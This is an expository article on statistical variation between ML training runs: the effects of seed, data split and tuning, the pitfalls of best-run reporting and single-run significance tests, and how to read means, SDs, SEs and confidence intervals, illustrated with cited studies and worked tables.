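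More thorough tuning would probably not have removed the variation due to hyperparameter search. In most cases the spread between searches settled before the 50th configuration and shrank little between the 50th and the 200th. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more complicated search spaces, such as those in automated searches for network designs.

For the three classification tasks, the spread from changing the data was close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard deviation expected for accuracy p on n test examples. So this variation came mostly from the choice of test examples rather than training examples. With a fixed split, the reported SD excludes this variation, but it still affects any conclusion about new data.

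Training data can also be the main source of variation between runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained software agents by reinforcement learning on three tasks, using three separate draws of training data with eight seeds each. The data draw accounted for about 16 to 22% of the variance on two of the tasks and 48% on the hardest. The seed accounted for at most 10%, and most of the remainder was variation between runs that neither the seed nor the data explained by itself. Three draws allow only a rough estimate of the data's share, but varying only the seed would have missed a large part of the variation.

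### What five runs are worth after one round of tuning

The shared choices affect all five runs, so averaging the runs does not remove the effect of a lucky or unlucky choice. Bouthillier and colleagues express this in a formula that takes a few steps to derive.

Let σ² be the variance of a single final score over many repetitions of the whole experiment, including the tuning. Two runs within the same experiment use the same hyperparameters, so their scores tend to lie above or below the long-run average together. The correlation ρ measures this tendency, from 0 if the two scores are unrelated to 1 if the shared choices determine them completely.

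The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of terms. For k runs, that makes k variances of σ² each and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. The mean is the sum divided by k, and dividing by k divides the variance by k². Hence

variance of the mean = ( kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² ) / k² = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρσ².

The term σ²/k is the variance of the mean for independent runs, and it shrinks towards zero as k grows. The other term grows towards ρσ², so more runs cannot bring the variance of the mean below ρσ².

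With ρ = 0.3 and five runs, the variance of the mean is σ²/5 + 0.8 · 0.3σ² = 0.44σ². With n independent runs it would be σ²/n, so the five runs give as precise a mean as 1/0.44, or about 2.3, independent runs. Adding more runs can never raise this number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The next table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Runs after one tuning | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
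|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The reported SD does not show this, because the luck of the tuning shifts all five scores by the same amount. The spread between them reflects only the remaining variance, (1 − ρ)σ². Calculating the uncertainty of the mean from this spread underestimates it, both because the SD is too small and because the calculation treats the five runs as independent.

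For example, the scores of method A have a variance of 0.183 and an SD of 0.43. Dividing the SD by √5, as is usual, gives an uncertainty of 0.19 points for A's mean. If ρ is 0.3, however, 0.183 is 70% of σ², so σ² is about 0.26. The variance of the mean is 0.44 times σ², and its square root is 0.34 points. If ρ is the same for B, the uncertainty of the 0.60-point gap between A and B rises from 0.24 to 0.43 points, and the gap falls from about 2.5 times its uncertainty to 1.4 times.

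The value 0.3 is an assumption that cannot be tested with the five runs. To estimate ρ, a researcher would have to repeat the tuning several times and measure how much the resulting means vary.

### Changing everything except the tuning

The direct remedy is to tune again for every final run, so that the runs share only the available data. This usually takes too much compute. The researcher in our example would need 305 runs per method instead of 65. When Bouthillier and colleagues computed an average over 100 runs, the procedure took 1,070 hours with a separate search for each run and 21 hours with a single search.

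To test how good the version that needs less compute can get, they tuned the hyperparameters once, trained up to 100 times, and repeated this 20 times from different starting choices to see how much the means varied. The variation depended strongly on what they changed between the training runs.

Changing only the initial weights, which the paper calls the predominant practice, did little to make the mean more precise. On the task where it worked best, the mean of 100 such runs was about as precise as the mean of two fully independent runs. When only the data split changed, 100 runs were equivalent to between two and ten independent runs, depending on the task. When everything except the hyperparameters changed, they were equivalent to between two and 100. This last approach came closest to the full procedure on the protein task, possibly because tuning had caused relatively little variation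 there.

Letting more sources of variation differ between runs makes the mean more precise, as the formula shows. Suppose the seed accounts for 50% of the variance σ², the data split for 40% and the tuning for 10%. If all five runs share one split and one tuning, ρ is 0.5 and the runs are as informative as 1.7 independent runs. If each of the five runs gets its own split but they still share one tuning, the effects of the splits average out, ρ falls to 0.1 and the runs are as informative as 3.6 independent runs.

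The SD between the runs also rises, in this example from 0.71σ to 0.95σ. The reported SD will therefore tend to be larger when the split changes for each run than when only the seed changes, even though the mean is more reliable. The remaining error comes from the single hyperparameter search, which may happen to choose values that suit one split or seed better than most others.

The calculation treats the splits as independent, but they all come from one dataset and share many examples. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) uses a formula of the same form, derived by Nadeau and Bengio in 2003, for repeated splits. A rule of thumb sets the correlation, ρ, equal to the share of the data in the test set. With a 20% test set, ρ would be 0.2, and no number of splits would be worth more than five independent ones.

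Eve and colleagues found that the rule is too pessimistic. On real data, 20 splits reduced the noise from the limited test set as much as a test set up to 11 times larger would have. The gain varied between learning algorithms and applies only to the noise in measuring a trained model, not to differences between trained models. Repeated splitting is most useful for small datasets, such as collections of medical images. If researchers resplit a benchmark that has an official split, they can't compare their results directly with published scores.

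### Whether a lucky seed produces a better model

When two runs of the same method score 84.1 and 84.9, either the second model is better in general or it happens to do better on that particular test set. Jordan argues that the second explanation is nearly always the right one for standard image classifiers.

His evidence comes from the 60,000 networks he trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. He split the 10,000 test images in half and selected the quarter of the networks that scored best on one half. If these networks were really better, they should also have done well on the other half. They were only 0.02 points better than average there, and the single best network was not above average at all. Picking the best-scoring of many seeds would therefore not have produced a better network.

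Jordan then tested whether the networks' errors on different images are related. Each image has its own error rate, the share of the 60,000 networks that get it wrong. Writing εᵢ for the error rate of image i, and assuming that an error on one image has no bearing on errors on other images, the variance of the test score between runs is

(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This is the variance one would get by tossing a separate biased coin for each image. The predicted SD was 0.145 points, and the measured SD was 0.149. In one pair of difficult images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 0.362 · 0.607 = 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did.

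The measured variance is slightly larger than the predicted variance, and the difference shows how much the networks differ in real quality. Jordan used it to estimate that the networks' accuracies would have an SD of only 0.033 points on unlimited new images of the same kind. The variance in real quality is about a twentieth of the variance on the test set.

He also proved that a large spread on a test set is unavoidable for networks that are calibrated across runs. Calibrated means, for example, that among the images that 30% of the networks label "cat", about 30% are cats. If such networks distinguish two classes and hardly differ in real quality, the variance of their test scores is approximately the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test images. An error rate of 10% on 10,000 images gives an SD of 0.22 points. The formula closely matched the measured spread on 511 two-class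 tasks that Jordan made by grouping CIFAR-10's classes in different ways.

Repeated runs are still needed to compare methods, despite Jordan's result. If someone trained two equally good methods once each, the difference between their scores on his test set would vary by chance, with an SD of about 0.21 points. This variation affects the comparison even though it doesn't reflect the models' quality, and averaging over more runs reduces it.

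More runs do not remove the luck of the test sample, and Jordan's figures give a rough idea of how much remains. His networks had an average error rate of 5.58%, for which √(p(1 − p)/n) gives an SD of 0.23 points between random test sets of 10,000 images, or a variance of 0.053. Unrelated errors account for 0.145² = 0.021 of this variance. The other 0.032 arises because a test set may contain unusually many or few difficult images, which affects every run alike. The shared fraction of the variance, ρ, is therefore about 0.6, and five runs on one test set estimate accuracy on new images only about as well as one and a half runs would if each had its own test set. When two methods are compared on the same test set, part of this shared luck cancels, because images that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other.

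### When the seed does change the model

Jordan found that his conclusion does not hold for some kinds of training. The table below compares the SD on the test set with his estimate of the SD on unlimited new data of the same kind.

| Training | SD on the test set | Estimated SD on new data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes through the data | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
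| Further training of the smaller BERT model | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Further training of the larger BERT model | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Networks trained only briefly differed in real quality, and so did versions of the larger BERT model, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable. Training the larger model several times and keeping the version with the best validation score is worthwhile, but doing the same with the smaller model would have almost no benefit.

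The other exception is test data that differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their estimated SD was 0.03 points on new photographs of the same kind but 0.26 points on a collection of sketches. He could not explain why the networks differ more on unfamiliar material.

Medical imaging often involves this kind of shift. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained published systems seven to ten times on unchanged data. The three systems that detect or assess cancer were tested on scans from different hospitals than their training scans. Their best and worst runs differed by 1.7 points for lung cancer, 2.3 for prostate cancer and 3.8 for pancreatic cancer, on a scale where 100 means the system ranks every patient with cancer above every patient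 without it. Each system averaged the predictions of at least five networks, which should have reduced the spread. A system that traces the outline of the pancreas used the same scans as the pancreatic cancer system but varied by only 0.2 points, so unfamiliar test data alone do not explain the differences.

The seed can also have lasting effects on scores other than classification accuracy. Dufour and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator 25 times and generated ten sets of images with each resulting network. The FID had an SD of 0.14 between image sets from one network and 0.44 between networks, about 3.2 times as much. The best of the 250 scores was 33.59 and the worst 35.69. Generating a new set of images is comparable to testing a classifier on new examples. The differences between networks persisted across image sets, whereas they would mostly have disappeared if Jordan's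 explanation applied here.

These differences may not be visible, since the FID can react to changes that people do not notice. They also depend partly on how the researcher uses the network. When Dufour and colleagues adjusted guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the images have to match their class, the relative spread fell by about half and several networks changed rank. Training larger networks did not reduce the relative spread, as the SD stayed at roughly 1 to 2% of the FID across four sizes.

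*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports the largest spread. An image classifier is certifiably robust on an image if a program can prove that its answer stays the same under any pixel change below a given size. Le and Cao trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits and tried to certify each on 100 test images. The networks' accuracies had an SD of only 0.06 points, but for one size of change, the share of images certified per network had a mean of 54% and an SD of 28.9 points.

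The limited number of images explains little of this variation. The formula for the test sample gives an SD of about 5 points for 100 images. Le and Cao also repeated Jordan's experiment with two halves of the images, and the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31 and the SD was at most 11.8 points, so luck with the test images probably explains more of the variation there.

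Two features of the experiment exaggerate the contrast between accuracy and robustness. Le and Cao stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached a set threshold, which forces the accuracies close together. They also measured the SD of 28.9 points at the size of change where the average network passes about half the time. Near that point, a small difference in how much change a network tolerates decides whether it passes on most images or on few. Even so, a researcher who certifies one network from one seed learns little about the method that produced it.

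In reinforcement learning, one can separate the real differences from the noise more directly, because it is easy to test the same trained agent again. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of agent to find a ball on small maps, with 30 seeds each. One agent had a memory and the other did not. He tested every agent on the same 64 maps and repeated the test three times, since the agents choose their moves partly at random. He describes the result of seed s on map m in repetition r as

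y = μ + aₛ + bₘ + (ab)ₛₘ + e.

Here aₛ is the general quality of the agent from seed s, bₘ is how easy map m is, (ab)ₛₘ is how well this agent happens to suit this map, and e is the random variation in a single attempt. All agents face the same maps, so bₘ does not contribute to the differences between them.

For the agent without memory, the variances were 0.0032 for aₛ, 0.0184 for (ab)ₛₘ and 0.1313 for e. Each score is an average over 64 maps, so the last two variances are divided by 64, giving 0.0003 and 0.0021. About 58% of the variance between seeds therefore comes from real differences in general quality, 5% from suitability to these particular maps and 37% from chance in the attempts. In Jordan's networks, real differences in quality accounted for about 5%. For the agent with memory, chance in the attempts accounted for 16%.

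The share of variance due to noise depends on the score. Researchers sometimes record only whether an agent has "acquired" a task, defined here as passing a threshold at two consecutive checks during training. For the agent with memory, 76% of the variance in this yes-or-no result was noise. When Reveron-Fonseca tested the same saved agents again, the result changed for eight of the 30. Repeating the tests helps with a score like this, but for the success rate at the end of training, only more seeds help much.

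Conclusions about new maps require more maps. Estimating the gap between the two agents to within 5 points would take 21 seeds if the conclusion concerned only these 64 maps. For new maps it would take 178, because the estimate then also depends on how easy the maps are, and different maps are easy for each agent.

In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek language models, the uncertainty from retraining was about twice as large as the field's usual error bar, which accounts only for the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions.

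The amount of training data also affects how much runs differ, and more data do not always make the results more stable. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a quantity and its uncertainty on 10 to 2,000 examples, repeating each experiment 50 times with newly drawn data. For some methods, the results varied most at an intermediate size. At the worst size on a dataset of bicycle rentals, a single run had a 5.9% chance of falling within 10% of the average over all 50. Changing the quantity that training minimizes removed much of this instability, which suggests that the instability came partly from the methods and not just from small samples.

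An SD can also hide rare failures. Bouthillier and colleagues found scores close to a normal distribution on four of their five tasks. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each and often found non-normal distributions, especially for networks that forecast time series. These networks had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers did. Among the image classifiers, a good average score did not indicate a small spread. If one run in twenty goes badly wrong, a researcher who trains five networks has a 77% chance of seeing no failures.

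## Why one run, or the best run, cannot compare two methods

Many papers compare two methods using one run of each, or the best of several runs, and add a significance test to rule out chance. Reimers and Gurevych checked how often this leads to a false conclusion by comparing a method with itself. Any significant difference between two copies of the same method is a false positive, so a sound procedure with the usual threshold of 0.05 should produce false positives in about 5% of comparisons.

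### 100,000 runs of one method

The experiment covered seven tasks in which a network labels the words of a text, for example marking the names of people and places. For each task, Reimers and Gurevych trained the same network 100,000 times, changing only the random numbers. They randomly assigned half of the runs to one method and half to an identical method with a different name. They scored the runs by F1, which combines the share of the network's labels that are correct with the share of the true items it finds.

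They first compared single runs with a bootstrap test, which redraws the test examples at random 10,000 times to measure how much the difference between two models depends on the particular examples. They then imitated a common way of choosing a model by keeping the run with the highest validation score out of 50 for each method, and applied the same test to the two selected runs. They repeated this 1,000 times. Finally, they compared 25 runs with 25 runs using Welch's t-test, which treats each run as one observation.

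The table shows how often the difference was significant in each comparison. The last column shows how well the validation scores predicted the order of the test scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

| Task | One run each | Best of 50 each | 25 runs each | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (ACE 2005) | 29.0% | 24.9% | 4.7% | 0.15 |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% | 0.24 |
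| Phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% | 0.26 |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% | 0.23 |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2% | 25.7% | 4.8% | 0.42 |
| German names (GermEval 2014) | 26.8% | 16.7% | 4.9% | 0.33 |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% | −0.02 |

Comparing single runs gave a false positive rate two to seven times what it should have been. Choosing the best of 50 runs lowered the rate only a little. Comparing 25 runs of one method with 25 of the other brought it to about 5% on every task, as did a Wilcoxon test on the same runs.

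### What a test on single runs measures

The bootstrap test worked correctly. Its null hypothesis is that two trained models would score equally well on unlimited new text. Two runs of the same method can produce models that would score differently, and in that case rejecting the hypothesis is correct. The mistake is to conclude that the better model came from a better method.

The task with English names shows where the 31% comes from. A difference of about 0.42 points was enough for significance, while 95% of the differences between two runs of the same method were below 0.83 points. If these differences follow a normal distribution, 0.83 is 1.96 SDs, so their SD was about 0.42. The threshold for significance was therefore about one SD, and a normal variable lies more than one SD from its mean 32% of the time. For the other six tasks, the same calculation comes within three percentage points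 of the measured rate.

More generally, let s be the SD of the difference that comes from the limited number of test examples, and let σ be the SD of real quality between runs. The difference between two runs of one method has a variance of s² + 2σ², because each run contributes its own σ². The test allows only for s² and reports significance when the difference exceeds 1.96s. With Z for a standard normal variable,

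false positive rate = P( |Z| > 1.96 · s / √(s² + 2σ²) ).

If s and σ are both 0.3 points, the rate is 26%. A test set four times as large halves s, which raises the rate to 51%. More test data therefore makes this kind of comparison more misleading, because the test becomes better at detecting real differences between models trained with the same method. Knopov and Shvai point out that a larger test set reduces only the noise from the examples, and that only more runs reduce the effect of the variation between runs.

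A single run does little harm when σ is close to zero, because the formula then gives a false positive rate close to 5%. Jordan's fully trained image classifiers hardly differ in real quality, and a similar calculation gives a rate of about 6% for them. For his networks trained with only four passes through the data, it gives about 44%. A researcher with one run per method cannot tell which case applies.

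Random choices made after training can cause the same problem. *Fewer Steps, Better Plans* (2026) examines navigation models that draw random numbers while planning a route. The researchers constructed comparisons with a true difference of zero, for example by subtracting the gap between two models under one evaluation seed from the same gap under another. They tested each comparison over 500 items, and on one dataset 9 of 24 such comparisons between models were statistically significant. These comparisons shared seeds and models, so 9 in 24 is not a reliable estimate of the error rate, but the result led the researchers to base their claims on three seeds wherever they had them.

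In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026), a network replaces part of a physical simulation and is scored by how many steps the simulation lasts. After one run each, doubling the network's width and giving more weight to critical parts of the simulation both looked clearly harmful. The researchers withdrew both conclusions after they trained one unchanged configuration five times and the simulation lasted 70, 73, 75, 89 and 102 steps.

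### Why choosing on validation data helps so little

Comparing only the best models from many training runs of each method is unreliable because the validation scores used to choose them are also noisy. Reimers and Gurevych explain this with two models from method A that have the same validation score.

| | True score | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model of A | 80% | 80 − 2 = 78% | 80 + 1 = 81% |
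| Second model of A | 76% | 76 + 2 = 78% | 76 − 1 = 75% |

Suppose the best model of method B scores 79% on the test set. Method A scores higher if the researcher happens to keep the first model and lower if she keeps the second, and she has no reason to prefer either based on their validation scores. The two models' test scores differ by six points. Two of those points come from luck on the test set, and the other four come from a real difference in quality that was hidden by luck on the validation set.

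In the real experiment, two models with equal validation scores could easily differ on the test set by the size of the 95% range, which was 0.69 points for English names and 3.68 points for the ACE events. Training more models did not solve the problem. For English names, the false positive rate stopped falling after about 40 to 50 runs per method and was still 21% with 100 runs.

A larger validation set would help. Researchers often keep it small to save examples for training, but Reimers and Gurevych recommend making it about as large as the test set. Size may not be the only cause of the low correlations, though. If the validation texts differ in kind from the test texts, a model can do better on one set without doing better on the other, no matter how many examples there are.

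### How far apart averages can be by chance

Averaging over runs removes much of the luck that remains when picking the best run. Reimers and Gurevych compared the mean scores of their two identical methods for different numbers of runs. In 95% of comparisons, the means differed by less than the number of F1 points shown in this table.

| Task | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
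| Entities (ACE 2005) | 1.21 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 4.32 | 2.41 | 1.93 | 1.39 | 0.97 |
| Phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| English names (CoNLL 2003) | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| German names (CoNLL 2003) | 1.61 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| German names (GermEval 2014) | 1.12 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 1.48 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

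The values fall roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the runs roughly halves them. With five runs per method, a gain of 0.3 points on English names could easily be chance, but the same gain on the phrase task would be hard to explain by chance. These figures are for this network on these datasets, and a different network would need a new table. For contests, Reimers and Gurevych propose that each team submit at least six runs and that the organizers report the mean and SD.

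### Reporting the best of several runs

A best score also depends on how many runs the researcher tried. For a normal distribution, the highest of n scores lies on average about

(0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is expected to be 1.16 SDs above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.25 SDs above it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximation for this expected maximum. The same selection effect inflates the winning validation score in a hyperparameter search, except that here all the runs use one configuration.

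Method A in our example has a mean of 84.34 and an SD of 0.43. If these were its true values, the best of five runs would average 84.84 and the best of 50 would average 85.31. Method B's best score in five runs is 85.3. A researcher who ran A 50 times and reported only the top score would probably see no difference between the methods, although B's mean is 0.60 points higher.

This calculation assumes that the researcher picks the run by its test score. If she picks it by its validation score, as she should, the expected test score is

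mean + ρ · SD · (expected maximum in SDs),

where ρ is now the correlation between validation and test scores across runs. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* gives rank correlations of only 0.10 and 0.18 for two networks with fixed hyperparameters. With a correlation of 0.2, the best of 50 runs of method A would score 84.53 on average, just 0.19 points above the mean.

Best-run reporting is therefore a poor way to compare methods, whether the correlation is low or high. When it is low, the chosen run is hardly better than a random one, and its score varies almost as much as a single run's. When it is high, the result depends on the number of tries, which papers seldom report. For one of the networks, which answers questions about children's books, the correlation rose to 0.83 when the hyperparameters varied too, and the expected test score then rose from 61.3% with one try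 to 63.3% with five. The paper also objects that a best score reports something that happened once, so no number of worse replications can refute it.

The best of several runs can still be the right quantity for someone who will train several models and use only one. For this case, the paper proposes reporting the expected test score of the best of n runs and stating n, such as five. The researcher trains more than n models, sorts them by validation score and averages their test scores, using the same weights as in the expected best score for a tuning budget. The result no longer rises with the number of models trained, and the researcher can give a confidence interval for it.

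Reporting a mean and an SD does not help if the researcher has selected the runs. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates this "seed hacking" with 500 runs of one image classifier at each of several privacy levels. The "proposed method" was the best three of ten runs drawn at random, and the "baseline" was three runs drawn at random. Over 1,000 repetitions, the difference was significant in a paired t-test 14% to 19% of the time, depending on the privacy level. The "proposed method" was better 35% to 40% of the time by a popular rule of thumb, which requires that the mean ± SD ranges do not overlap.

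Choosing a seed also invalidates the privacy guarantee of differentially private training, which adds random noise to protect the people in the training data. The seed determines the noise, so an attacker who knows how the researcher chose the seed knows more about the noise.

A lucky seed can raise the score most on small datasets. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) studied 2,047 tabular datasets, mainly with two classifiers that are not neural networks. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised the score on 92% of the datasets, but the effect disappeared in datasets of about 5,000 examples.

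### Picard's search for lucky seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tested how much searching for a good seed can change a result by training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. The mean accuracy was 90.02%, with an SD of 0.23 points. The worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points. Picard notes that researchers in computer vision widely regard a difference of that size as significant and worth publishing.

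He concluded that there are "black swans", seeds with radically different results. But one would expect extremes like these from so many draws. The approximation above puts the highest of 10,000 normal scores 3.86 SDs above the mean, at 90.91%, and the lowest the same distance below it, at 89.13%.

Picard also tested longer training and a larger dataset. In 500 runs of twice the length, the SD was still 0.20 points, and it did not shrink after accuracy levelled off. For ImageNet, he took three pretrained networks, replaced the last layer and trained each network further with 50 seeds. For each network, the SD was about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points. He thinks this understates the variation, because all 50 runs of a network shared nearly all their initial weights.

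Picard infers that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but his experiment cannot show this because he scored each network on only one set of images. Jordan later used two sets and found that, in fully trained networks, seeds that scored well on one set kept almost no advantage on the other. Picard's best seed would probably have scored near the average on a second set.

Picard also suspects, for reasons that do not depend on that inference, that selecting lucky runs has inflated many published results. A researcher who repeatedly changes small details of a network and reruns it draws new random numbers each time, and may keep a change only because its run was lucky. Conferences then select the most impressive results from thousands of submissions. Picard stresses that the methods do work, and he did not measure the inflation in actual papers.

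### The dispute over tuning the seed

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that researchers should optimize the seed on validation data like any other hyperparameter. He considers it safe to use seeds to choose a model, combine several models or measure how sensitive training is to chance. He considers it risky to use a single fixed seed, or to compare methods through runs that differ only in the seed. Of 85 papers on language processing, 24 used a single fixed seed and 24 made such comparisons.

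His objection to varying only the seed applies to the usual table of five runs. He argues that if the question is which method can produce the best model, most of those runs are irrelevant, because nobody would use the weaker models. He recommends finding the best model of each method, tuning the seed along with the other hyperparameters, and comparing the two models by resampling the test set. If the question is about all the models a network design can produce, runs that differ only in the seed are a "small biased slice" of them, so the other hyperparameters should vary too.

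Colas and colleagues, by contrast, do not count the seed as a hyperparameter. They say that choosing a seed means choosing among measurements, which biases the estimate of the mean. Their approach estimates the score to expect when someone trains the method again.

Colas and colleagues are right when the claim is about methods. To compare the best obtainable models, Bethard recommends essentially the same best-of-50 comparison used in the tagging experiment. It can show which of two finished models is better, which is what a leaderboard needs. But in that experiment it produced significant differences between identical methods in 9% to 29% of cases, so the winning model is weak evidence of which method would win if both searches were repeated.

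Tuning the seed also helps only when seeds produce models of different quality. Bethard's main examples are large pretrained language models, and Jordan's results for the larger BERT model support him. With the smaller BERT model, however, the 15% of seeds with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

The gain was also small in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which studies small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss, a measure of error, typically lowered the test loss by 0.003, while the best classifier design had a test loss 0.039 lower than a simple one. The researchers therefore advise working on the design first, though they still try several seeds.

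Bethard's point about the narrow slice is sound, since runs after a single round of tuning all depend on how lucky that tuning was. However, drawing all the hyperparameters at random measures average performance over many settings that no one would choose. Tuning again for every run avoids both problems, if there is enough compute.

Le and Cao object to tuning the seed even for a single network whose robustness a program will verify. They argue that a large gain from a new seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of its task. This is a fair warning about the method, but on their handwritten digits, the networks with lucky seeds kept their advantage on other images. Someone who needs one robust network for such images therefore has good reason to choose among several and then verify the chosen one on new images.

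The maker of the blood-cell instrument from the first section is in this position, but the e-mail company is not, because a seed that worked well on one customer's mail may not work well on another's. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) examined the popular belief that seed 42 gives better results than other seeds. None of the five seeds tested was consistently better across two standard collections of language tasks.

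## What a mean and standard deviation from five runs say

Even when nobody has picked out lucky runs, an entry like "84.34 ± 0.43" is easy to misread. The number after the ± sign can describe either how much a method's score varies from run to run or how precisely its mean is estimated from five runs.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

The University of Edinburgh course note recommends the SD for showing how much a single future model will typically differ from the method's average. More runs give a more accurate estimate of the SD but do not tend to make it smaller, because the variation between runs is a property of the method.

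The standard error (SE) describes the mean. It estimates how much the mean would vary if the researcher repeated the whole set of five runs many times. For n independent runs,

SE = SD / √n.

With five runs, the standard error is 0.45 times the standard deviation. Adding runs shrinks the standard error. If method A had the same standard deviation over 20 runs, its standard error would be 0.10 points instead of 0.19.

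A 95% confidence interval turns the SE into a range for the true mean:

mean ± t · SE.

With a very large number of runs, t is 1.96. With five it is 2.776, the value from the t distribution with n − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. It is larger because the SD is an estimate, and an estimate that is too small would otherwise make the interval too narrow. There are four degrees of freedom because the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so any four determine the fifth. Multiplying 2.776 by 0.447 gives 1.24, so the interval extends 1.24 SDs to either side of the mean.

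| | In SDs | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | | 84.34 | 84.94 |
| SD | 1 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| SE | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 1.24 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 95% interval | | 83.81 to 84.87 | 84.52 to 85.36 |

If the scores follow a normal distribution and the runs are independent, intervals calculated this way contain the true mean in 95% of experiments. Because the five runs share one round of tuning, the interval for method A applies only to the hyperparameters chosen in that round.

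A bar of one SE on each side of the mean is also a confidence interval, but its confidence level is low. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, an article for pharmacologists, gives the level as 68% for large samples and only 58% for three measurements. For five runs it is 63%. A bar of two SEs on each side, which many people treat as a 95% interval, has a confidence level of 88% with five runs.

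The confidence interval does not show where the next run will score. For that, the calculation has to include both the uncertainty of the mean and the variation of the new run. With five runs the 95% range is

mean ± 2.776 · SD · √(1 + 1/5),

or about three SDs to either side. For method A it runs from 83.0 to 85.6, more than twice the width of the confidence interval.

Readers cannot tell how precise a reported mean is if the paper does not say whether the number after ± is a standard deviation (SD) or a standard error (SE). If 0.43 is the SD, the 95% interval for A's mean is ±0.53 points. If it is the SE, the SD is 0.96 and the interval is ±1.19 points.

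### How well five runs measure the SD

Five runs give only a rough idea of the SD. For normally distributed scores, its 95% interval goes from

SD · √( (n − 1) / χ²(0.975) ) to SD · √( (n − 1) / χ²(0.025) ),

where χ²(0.975) and χ²(0.025) are the values below which a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls 97.5% and 2.5% of the time. The chi-squared distribution describes sums of squared normal variables, such as the squared deviations in an SD. The statistics guide of the software company GraphPad gives the results for various sample sizes.

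| Runs | 95% interval for the true SD |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.29 times the observed SD |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 times |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 times |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.39 times |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 times |

Method A's true SD could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.23 points, and method B's anywhere from 0.20 to 0.97. The difference between 0.43 and 0.34 is no evidence that method B is more stable, although papers sometimes describe a new method as more stable because its SD is smaller. With five runs each, one SD would have to be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

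The SD is also too low on average, by about 6% with five runs and 11% with three, even with n − 1 in the denominator. Dividing by n − 1 makes the variance correct on average, but taking the square root introduces a small bias. If two experiments give variances of 1 and 9, for example, the average variance is 5, which corresponds to an SD of 2.24, but the average of the two SDs is only 2. For normal scores, dividing a five-run SD by 0.94 corrects the bias, which would raise method A's SD from 0.43 to 0.46. This correction is tiny compared with the width of the interval, so researchers rarely make it.

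A paper that compares many methods can estimate the SD more precisely by pooling, if it is reasonable to assume that all the methods vary equally. The pooled SD is the square root of the average of the methods' variances. With ten methods and five runs each, it has 40 degrees of freedom, and the interval narrows to between 0.82 and 1.28 times the pooled SD. The assumption can fail badly if one method is much less stable than the rest, and the pooled SD would then hide the difference.

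### Judging by overlapping error bars

Many people compare two methods by checking whether their error bars overlap. Biology students in *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing* commonly used overlap to decide whether a difference was significant. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which scientists compared pairs of results with 95% limits of ±1.0. In one pair, the bars overlapped but the difference was significant, and a large majority wrongly judged the two methods equivalent.

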